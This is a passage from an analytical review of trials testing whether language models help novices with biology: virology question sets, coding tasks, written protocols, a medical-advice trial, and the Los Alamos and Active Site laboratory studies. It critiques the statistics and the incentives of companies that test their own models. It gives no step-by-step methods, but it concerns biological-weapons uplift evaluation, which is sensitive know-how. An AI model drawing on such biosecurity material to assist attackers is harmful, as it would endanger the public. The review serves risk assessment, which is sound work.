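None of the twelve participants with Mythos Preview produced a complete protocol, but this is only partly reassuring. If they were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Their results suggest a much lower rate, because most were several errors away from success. However, a sample of twelve provides little evidence about how good the best protocol from a thousand people would be.

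Larger trials would help, but they would also expose more people to dangerous information, which is why OpenAI deliberately kept its numbers down. It admitted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check, and it supervised the experts in person at a secure site. Supervision, software and specialist graders are also expensive. OpenAI noted that the usual statistical rules do more to prevent false alarms than to avoid missing real dangers. Researchers could address this without recruiting more participants by reporting the largest uplift consistent with their data as well as the average.

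### Companies that test their own models

A developer that finds high uplift may have to delay or restrict a product, so it has a motive to find little. As Walsh described in 2024, studies paid for by AI companies invite suspicion, but independent researchers often can't get the unreleased or unrestricted models that a good trial requires. RAND's trouble with refusals is an example of this access problem.

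Anthropic's arrangements answer part of the objection. Outside contractors supplied the novices, Deloitte graded their plans and designed the virology trial, and Anthropic registered its thresholds for Opus 4.5 in advance. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested that model before release. For Opus 4, the company also added safeguards after a result that its own rule would have allowed it to call acceptable. Still, Anthropic chooses the tasks, sets the thresholds, withholds some results as too sensitive to publish and makes the final decision. The Next Web notes that the trust that helps oversee the company can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports but has not done so.

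*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of material Anthropic published, objects that the company had built no new automated tests for CB-2 since at least May 2026. It also estimates that, in one test of biological design, the human experts had two to ten times the resources the model had. If so, the comparison made the model look weaker than it was. Both criticisms concern tests of the model alone rather than trials with people.

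Companies that publish nothing avoid such scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic, not for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently leaves out OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which was then 18 months old and tested a model the company had long since surpassed. Much of the public evidence on written plans since 2024 therefore describes one company's models, and may not apply to models with different training or weaker safeguards.

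## Novices on biology questions and computational tasks

Scoring answers against a key or testing programs by computer depends less on graders' opinion than scoring written plans does. In February 2026, the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, released a study of novices on both question-answering and programming tasks. In the study, Zhang and colleagues let participants use models from several companies side by side, as a person working at home could.

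### How the study worked

The 57 participants formed two groups that did different work. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months on 206 questions from six sets. They alternated between conditions, doing one question with models and the next with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. This group had four tasks: three in coding and one long design task in virology. Most did only one, which the researchers assigned at random along with the condition.

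Participants had up to 90 minutes per question in most sets and up to 13 hours for the long task. The assisted novices could use models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also use Claude Opus 4 from halfway through the study, when Anthropic released it. Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

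Alternation compares each person with themselves, so one gifted participant cannot skew the result. But it is not random assignment, and what a person learns from a model on one question may help them answer the next one without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

A more serious weakness is that only ten people produced all the answers to the six question sets. If a few of them were unusually good with chatbots, the whole result would shift, and some had experience testing models or writing prompts. The label "novice" was also applied loosely, since one person working without a model mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

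### Scores with and without a model

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which gives the headline odds ratio of 4.16. With a 5% baseline, the confidence interval for that ratio corresponds to an assisted accuracy of about 12% to 27%, so even the lower bound is more than double the baseline.

Novices did better with a model than without one on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.051 without a model and 0.277 with one, where 1 means every answer was right. Experts without a model scored 0.222. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.104 without a model and 0.413 with one, and experts scored 0.310. Experts scored higher than assisted novices on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, at 0.325 compared with 0.253.

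The marking partly explains why the scores without a model are so low. Each question on these three tests lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. A person who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question with four statements right, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. Assisted novices' answers needed fewer changes than unassisted novices' answers on all three tests at every checkpoint, so the uplift does not depend on the all-or-nothing marking.

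The largest difference was on a coding task, where novices averaged 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. About 15 people did each coding task. If the researchers marked this one as pass or fail, the scores would fit seven successes among nine people with models and one among six without, which is a large gap in a very small sample. Assisted novices also did better on a second coding task, and everyone in both groups scored zero on the third. Almost 90% of the assisted participants gave no sign that the models' safeguards had made their work difficult.

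### What it means to outscore an expert

The Virology Capabilities Test is designed to measure practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 specialists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other specialists reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio then removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, and Zhang and colleagues used 60 of them.

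Removing those questions almost guarantees a lower internet-only score. The gap on this test shows how much models help with virology problems that people can't solve with a search engine. It probably overstates how much models would help with virology questions in general, many of which a patient person could look up.

The experts' low score is also weaker evidence of poor expertise than it seems. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched it only 22% of the time, even in their own specialities. SecureBio suggests that models do better because their training data contain the views of many specialists. It also found questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may sometimes be wrong.

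The experts also had much less time, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question while novices could spend 90. With equal time, the experts might well have come out ahead on the virology test, where they trailed by only 0.055. Zhang and colleagues did not test experts who used models, and such experts might have outscored everyone.

The paper concludes that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". The evidence is good for expertise, at least on questions that someone else has already written down, but much weaker for tacit knowledge. Every task in the paper took place on a computer, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a laboratory trial with similar models, found no significant gain on its main measure.

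### The long task that showed no gain

For the longest task, participants had two hours to study a published virology paper and up to 11 more hours for six linked pieces of design work. Those with models scored 0.534 on average and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with models did better on one of the six pieces and worse on three.

Zhang and colleagues think that giving everyone the key paper removed the models' main advantage, since participants still had to understand the relevant research but no longer had to find it. One person who worked without a model similarly wrote that the task needed a model less than others did because it involved little searching or summarising.

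This explanation is plausible, but the researchers' analysis of participants' notes suggests that models helped more by correcting errors than by supplying information. They estimate that access to models raised the share of answers in which people corrected a major error by 37 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 67. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, in which only 17% of assisted participants corrected a major error, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers also relied on a language model to classify the notes. For both reasons, the notes are weak evidence about why models helped.

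Alternatively, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because each condition had only seven or eight people. The result still counts against a claim by Scale Labs, the company's research arm, that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks.

### Why models often did better alone

On most of the tests, adding a novice to a model lowered the score.

| Test | Assisted novices | Models alone |
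|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.438 (o3, all 322 questions) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

The losses are odd because participants could have scored about as well as a strong model by pasting in each question and copying its answer. About 80% did ask a model for a direct answer at some point, so the losses must have come from how they asked, which model they chose or what they did with the reply.

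Part of the gap between participants' scores and the models' standalone scores came from a failure to elicit what the models could do. The best standalone score belongs to whichever model turned out to be strongest, and participants couldn't have known which that was. But they scored below even the average model on most of the tests, so the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. The wording of requests also mattered. When the models were tested alone, they were instructed to find every correct statement, whereas one participant complained that a model had looked only for the best match when several answers were possible.

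Participants also distrusted good answers. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt when comparing answers from different models. (These percentages fit 77 records, more than the number of participants, so some people were evidently counted more than once.) Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This association may not be causal, since people may defer more on questions that are easy for models, but it is what one would expect if novices often replaced right answers with wrong ones. Under the all-or-nothing marking, changing a single statement could make a correct answer wrong.

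Checking a model's answer makes sense only if the person has something to check it against. A novice who doubts an answer on the virology test will probably turn to a search engine, but SecureBio chose questions that searching would not settle. That leaves the novice's own judgement, which is unreliable in an unfamiliar field. Unlike the consultants who over-relied on GPT-4, these novices could rarely have found the answer unaided, and they would often have done better by trusting the model more.

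Researchers could separate the effects of poor prompts from those of poor judgement by showing novices the strongest model's answer to each question and letting them keep or change it. The novices would not have to prompt the model, so any drop below the model's own score would come from distrust or bad checking.

Humanity's Last Exam seems to show the opposite pattern, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended problems. The evidence for this is slight, because participants attempted only 18 of the exam's questions. A score of 0.278 therefore corresponds to five right answers, with a confidence interval from about 10% to over 50%. A few participants had also found some of its questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using the exam early.

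Standalone scores are flawed too, because a model usually gets no credit for a question it refuses. Two of the four models refused most or all of the long virology task, so it means little that assisted novices beat the models' average on it. SecureBio later found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on its pathogen and molecular biology tests but did very well on the rest.

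The models have improved since the study. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on the virology test in November 2025, and SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that beat every earlier score. If novices keep overruling the models' correct answers, their scores will rise more slowly than the models' scores.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

The gap between a model and its user can be wider still when people have to describe the problem themselves. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people chosen to resemble the British adult population. Participants read a scenario written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do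 about it. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). People who relied on other sources identified it in over 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling a doctor, in over 56% of cases, compared with about 44% for the people who used them.

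Many participants did not know what information the model needed and tended to give it in pieces. Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly developing the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

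*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) stresses that poor descriptions were only one cause. The models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants could not tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. The same failures of judgement seem to have lowered the biology novices' scores.

The biology novices scored about half as well as the models alone on the molecular biology test and 70% as well on LAB-Bench, while the medical participants scored little more than a third as well. The biology novices probably came closer to the models' scores because each problem was already written out as a question they could copy. Someone whose experiment has failed has no such text and must decide which details matter, much like a patient describing symptoms. Biology tests that supply the question may therefore overstate how much help a novice would get in practice.

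Models also helped the biology novices but not the lay people in the medical trial. Lay people with a search engine already identified the condition in more than 40% of cases, so a model had to be quite useful just to match that. The biology novices started much lower, so even badly used help could raise their scores. The medical trial used models from late 2024. Newer models may respond with better questions of their own, but the trial's participants would still have difficulty recognising a good answer.

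### When a person and a model do better together

Losses of this kind were common before chatbots. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

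People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the review shows how this can happen. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust the AI, while those who know it less well accept its mistakes and overrule its correct answers. The biology novices were much weaker than the models, so one would expect from the review both of the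 study's main findings, a large gain over working without a model and a loss compared with the model alone.

The review does not show that such losses are inevitable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions where participants learned whether their answers were right. The combination did slightly better than the better of the human or AI alone when participants got this feedback, by 0.12, and worse by 0.17 when they did not. The evidence is tentative because both estimates are compatible with no difference and none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback.

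The staff who ran the sessions in the biology study did not have the answers to most of the questions, so they could not have told participants when they had been right to trust a model. Outside a study, a novice could learn how far to trust a model much faster from code, which either runs or fails, than from slow experiments.

### Confidence and accuracy

Participants in both conditions were badly overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, assisted novices averaged about 0.45 and the internet-only group about 0.35, whereas well-calibrated participants would always have been right.

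Zhang and colleagues conclude that models improved novices' calibration, because assisted novices scored higher at the same level of confidence. But the assisted novices may not have become better at judging their own answers. If two groups are equally sure of all their answers, the group with more right answers will look better calibrated. It would be better to test whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

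Assisted novices also reported complete or nearly complete confidence much more often, so they may have made more confident mistakes in total. For example, if they were fully confident in 50 answers out of 100 and the internet-only group in 20, then at the accuracies above, the assisted novices would be certain of about 27 wrong answers and the others of about 13. Someone who acted on those answers could waste weeks of work before discovering the errors.

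## Novices in the laboratory

Few studies have compared novices doing hands-on biology with and without a language model. The two with detailed public results are a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and Active Site's trial with 153 people. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, operate unfamiliar equipment and keep living cells healthy, so they could not just hand in what a model wrote, as many professionals in the writing experiment did.

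### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure in research. Five, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode. The work took three days, and each day's work depended on the previous day's. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

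| Participants who succeeded | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All three days, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Protein found in the final sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's overall result is that three of five people succeeded in the internet-only group and four of five in the o1 group. However, when the researchers tested the final samples, they found the protein in only two from the internet-only group and three from the o1 group. The groups differ by one person on both measures, and the o1 group would come out ahead half the time even if o1 made no difference. The gap on the first attempt is wider, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in o1's favour about one time in four.

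Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck. They might suggest how to word another question to the model, without revealing the next step, and they gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers watch people attempt more of the procedure, but the pilot can't show how many novices would have succeeded without expert help. The help may also have hidden part of o1's benefit if the internet-only group needed more of it.

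In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and talk, because they expected beginners to prefer it to text. They observed that volunteers found it distracting. It interrupted them with questions, and some disliked its voice or struggled to point the camera at their work. It also repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but volunteers then complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake of this kind can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

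### Which tasks to choose and what to record

The pilot is most useful for its advice on later trials. Safety comes first, and harmless starting materials do not guarantee it, because a beginner might combine them in a hazardous way. Few people should be able to complete the task without AI, which was not true of the pilot's task. The task should also resemble something the attacker in question would need to do, using equipment such a person could get. Romero-Severson and colleagues also want researchers to divide the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which shows where novices go wrong. Researchers should use measurements to decide who succeeded, because observers' impressions are too subjective.

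Finding a task that is both very hard and realistic may take many trial runs, so the researchers suggest starting with a realistic task and adding obstacles, such as a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. This is practical, but the choice of obstacles could determine the result. They propose problems that people without AI would find hard to diagnose, and a trial will tend to show uplift if models solve its problems well. The consulting researchers did the opposite by choosing a case that GPT-4 would get wrong.

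Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should aim for detailed description and not rely on formal significance tests, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes novices make at each stage and how novices use the model, because developers could act on that information. For example, if novices depend on a model to operate laboratory equipment, its developer could make it refuse to give such instructions, though this would also inconvenience legitimate users.

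The advice about what to record is good, but it doesn't justify abandoning significance tests. Researchers assign people at random because people differ, and those differences matter less in larger trials. Description can show how a model helped or misled someone, but not how often people would have done as well without the model. Without a test or confidence interval, readers also can't tell whether the difference between three of five and four of five could easily be due to chance.

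Their rule of thumb for the size of a study is also doubtful. They suggest that the assisted group should be about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the study would need 100 assisted participants, so that researchers can catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But researchers can infer little about how often people succeed from how often they give up, and if each participant had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would still have no successes more than a third of the time.

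### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, planned a trial large enough for a formal test. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of their biology experience. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100.

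The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and 76 to have access to only the internet, with AI summaries blocked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before learning which group they were in. Neither group could message other people, post on forums or study the tasks outside the sessions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous conversations, so refusals were less likely to distort the result than they were in RAND's study.

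The study had five tasks. A warm-up tested whether participants could measure small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The final task was measuring an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

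Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to grow cells successfully before trying to produce the virus.

Blinded staff measured the coded samples with instruments, and the researchers wrote their analysis code before they found out who was in which group.

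### The main result and why it does not mean "no effect"

The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the P value was 0.759. Most of the specialists and forecasters who made predictions before the result had expected models to help more.

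The result does not rule out a large effect of access to models in either direction. The interval includes effects ranging from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead.

The trial was large by the standards of the field, but too few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting the rise they assumed, from 18.8% without models to 40.4% with them. They expected 53% of the internet-only group to grow cells successfully, and 55% did. But they also expected 58.5% of that group to complete the DNA task, when only 18% did, and 42% to produce the virus, when only 12% did.

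With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2).

The trial provides evidence against a very large absolute effect. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, well short of the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. In relative terms, however, the planned gain was a risk ratio of about 2.1, which the data do not rule out.

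### Results on the individual tasks

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
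| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The evidence of a benefit is strongest for growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result calls for caution because the analysis leaves out people who dropped out, and because all the P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. Two-sided tests would roughly double the two P values for this task, to about 0.1 for everyone and 0.05 for the regular attenders. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each to measure a distinct skill.

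People with models also did better on other measures of cell growing. They succeeded about six days sooner on average (confidence interval about 1 to 11 days), if those who never succeeded are counted as having taken the whole trial. Among those who succeeded, people with models needed a median of three attempts and people without needed four. Together, these results make it likely that models helped people grow cells, though probably not by much.

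The model group's lead in producing the virus is harder to interpret, because participants had to grow cells first and more people with models reached the point where they could try. Among those who had grown cells, 26% of the people with models produced the virus, compared with 21% of the others. These are no longer randomly assigned groups, but the figures suggest that part of the models' apparent help with the virus came from getting more people to that stage.

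The DNA task seems to have lowered the model group's result on the main measure. The published rates imply that 14 people with models produced the virus, but only four of them also completed the DNA task. In the internet-only group, nine people produced the virus and five of them also completed the DNA task. If the models had helped as much with DNA as with the other work, the main result might well have been different.

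### What the researchers planned and what they added later

Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome and their use of one-sided tests before participants began. They registered the full analysis plan during the trial, before they knew who was in which group. In that plan they replaced the original statistical test with Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small numbers of successes. After the trial, still without knowing the groups, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original level, because they had supplied too little material for participants to reach the original level. They could not have chosen these changes to favour one group, though the easier standard may have raised the success rate in both.

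The results most favourable to models come from analyses outside that plan. One was a Bayesian analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. The researchers estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all.

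The same analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people with models completed them. The estimate is above 1 because the analysis also draws on results from the tasks on which people with models did better. This is reasonable if models help to a similar degree with all the tasks, but less so if they help with growing cells and hinder work on DNA. Active Site's summary for general readers gives this narrower range right after the success rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the interval around the trial's main result.

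The researchers also divided the work after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each one. For every step except the last one in the DNA task, that share was larger in the group with models, which makes 21 of the 22. (Active Site reports 16 out of 17, which matches the number of steps in the three core tasks alone.) In a Bayesian analysis, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks.

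A lead on 21 of the 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Someone who starts a task promptly and gets a long way counts towards every step they pass, so a few such people can put their group ahead on most of the task's steps.

The choice of steps also affects the result. The researchers had pre-registered a halfway mark for each task, and ten people in each group reached the mark for producing the virus. The later analysis replaced that mark with an easier one, on which the group with models was ahead. On the other three halfway marks, people with models did better, but not significantly. The most likely explanation for all these results is that models gave modest help, mainly with getting started and making progress. Confirming this would require a new trial with progress as its primary outcome.

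### How participants used the models

People with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer web searches than the internet-only group. They spent more time with the models than on any single website. Yet both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any other resource. This may overstate YouTube's usefulness somewhat, because each language model was counted separately and people who valued AI could have split their answers among several. But a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

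The researchers found that 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have given a model more information about a failed experiment than a beginner's description. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use.

Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of text exchanged was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with either a strong link or no link. For uploaded images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Participants decided how much to ask, and those who were struggling may have asked more. Scores on the reasoning test predicted success better, with an odds ratio of 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94).

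Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work does not seem to have been harder for one than the other. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues analysed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so some of the users' disappointment was probably justified.

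### What the trial leaves out

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain equipment or materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA task. But participants had at most 156 hours, could not ask another person for advice and lost access to the models at the end of each session. Someone working privately could go on for months. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

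AI use in the internet-only group seems to have done little to distort the comparison between the groups. Only four people in that group admitted to using AI during the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Seven others did not say whether they had used it, and some people may not have answered honestly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members have an interest in a reassuring result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered in advance which outcomes they would measure, analysed the data without knowing which group was which, and published their code. These precautions make it unlikely that the funding affected the main result.

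### Other hands-on trials and the lack of a rerun

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has also run laboratory studies with novices. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a language model, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. The report does not give the number of participants, their success rates or any results for people without a model. It therefore does not show whether the novices who succeeded needed the model.

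The link between use and success differs from what Hong and colleagues found, but the findings may not conflict. Persistent people may ask the model more questions and also succeed more often, regardless of how good its answers are. The studies may also have measured use differently. To learn whether heavier use helps, researchers would have to encourage a randomly chosen group of participants to consult the model more, for example by having them describe every failed attempt to it.

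AISI gives firmer figures for written work. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible virology protocol with a model than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some protocols written by models were feasible, but it does not say that novices carried them out. The Active Site participants had to choose a method, follow it and work out what had gone wrong, and the models gave them a much smaller advantage.

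Other hands-on studies provide little further evidence. Hong and colleagues mention one by Anthropic and describe the earlier studies as short, limited to ten or fewer participants, or both. No comparable trial of trained biologists appears to be public, although Anthropic's written trials suggest that biologists also benefit from using models.

No rerun of the Active Site trial with 2026 models is public either, so the best laboratory evidence covers models that are more than a year old. Participants had GPT-5, the newest major release they used, for only about the last two weeks of the trial. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work, and the University of Virginia commentator is assembling a team for larger studies.

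METR (2026) explains why such trials are slow to appear. This one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR argues that the main obstacle is finding people who can run such a study, rather than money, since a major biology benchmark costs a comparable amount. It proposes running a trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run before each release. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap.

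The proposal works only if a company can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result. A company can do this for a model that runs on its own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded. METR acknowledges this limit, which is serious because an open model released just after a trial could be in use for months before the next trial tested a similar model.

If 6.6% of novices again succeed without a model, a new trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. Hong and colleagues originally aimed for a 90% chance of detection. If the model only doubled the success rate, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to meet that standard. A smaller trial could still be informative if it gave people more time, so that more of them finished.

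## Why the laboratory effect was small

In the Active Site trial, few novices in either group completed the core tasks, and access to models did not noticeably increase the number who did. The difficulty of the hands-on work could explain both results. Wrong advice from models could explain only the second, because the internet-only group did about equally badly without it.

### Know-how that is hard to put into words

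The most common explanation is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people gain through practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that experts could write down but mostly have not. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as keeping a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together.

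In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of a written instruction to handle a liquid gently. How gently depends on the material, the volume and the instrument. An experienced biologist can feel the difference, but a beginner may ruin the sample without knowing why. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and then failing under supervision.

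On this account, better answers from a model do not necessarily lead to better laboratory work, because the novice must still turn text into movements and notice when something looks wrong. This would explain why novices with models did much better on written biology questions but only slightly better in the laboratory. It also fits the participants' preference for YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work.

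The results on individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. Growing cells is a standard example of a task that requires tacit knowledge, because biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher. Within that group, scores on the reasoning test predicted who would succeed, but earlier experience of biology did not. This is weak evidence because none of the participants had much experience, but it suggests that success depended on working out what to do as well as on dexterity.

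The warm-up task shows how quickly people can pick up a basic manual skill. So few participants could measure liquids accurately at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks. By the end of the trial, about four in five had met the original standard.

The trial's results don't fit well with the explanation that poor handling kept the models from helping. If that were the reason, the models should have helped least with the most delicate work and most with problems that people can solve at a computer. But the clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, and people with models did slightly worse at joining DNA, a task that begins with a problem solved at a computer. According to Hong and colleagues, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for the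 DNA task. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but the two groups requested the right ones about equally often.

### A recount of the DNA task

Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, investigated the rival explanation, that the models gave wrong advice. They used chat transcripts, laboratory notebooks and other records to reconstruct what participants with models had done on the DNA task. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method of joining them. The researchers expected that models could help with this choice because it required no manual skill.

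In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of them included the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on work appeared to be 21%. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People remaining | Lost at this stage |
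|---|---|---|
| Had access to models | 77 | n/a |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 17 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a final choice of materials that could not have worked. Only 29 people could have succeeded with what they used, so the success rate for the hands-on work may have been as high as 41%. This matters for forecasts because a better model could correct a wrong choice even if the user's hands-on skill did not improve.

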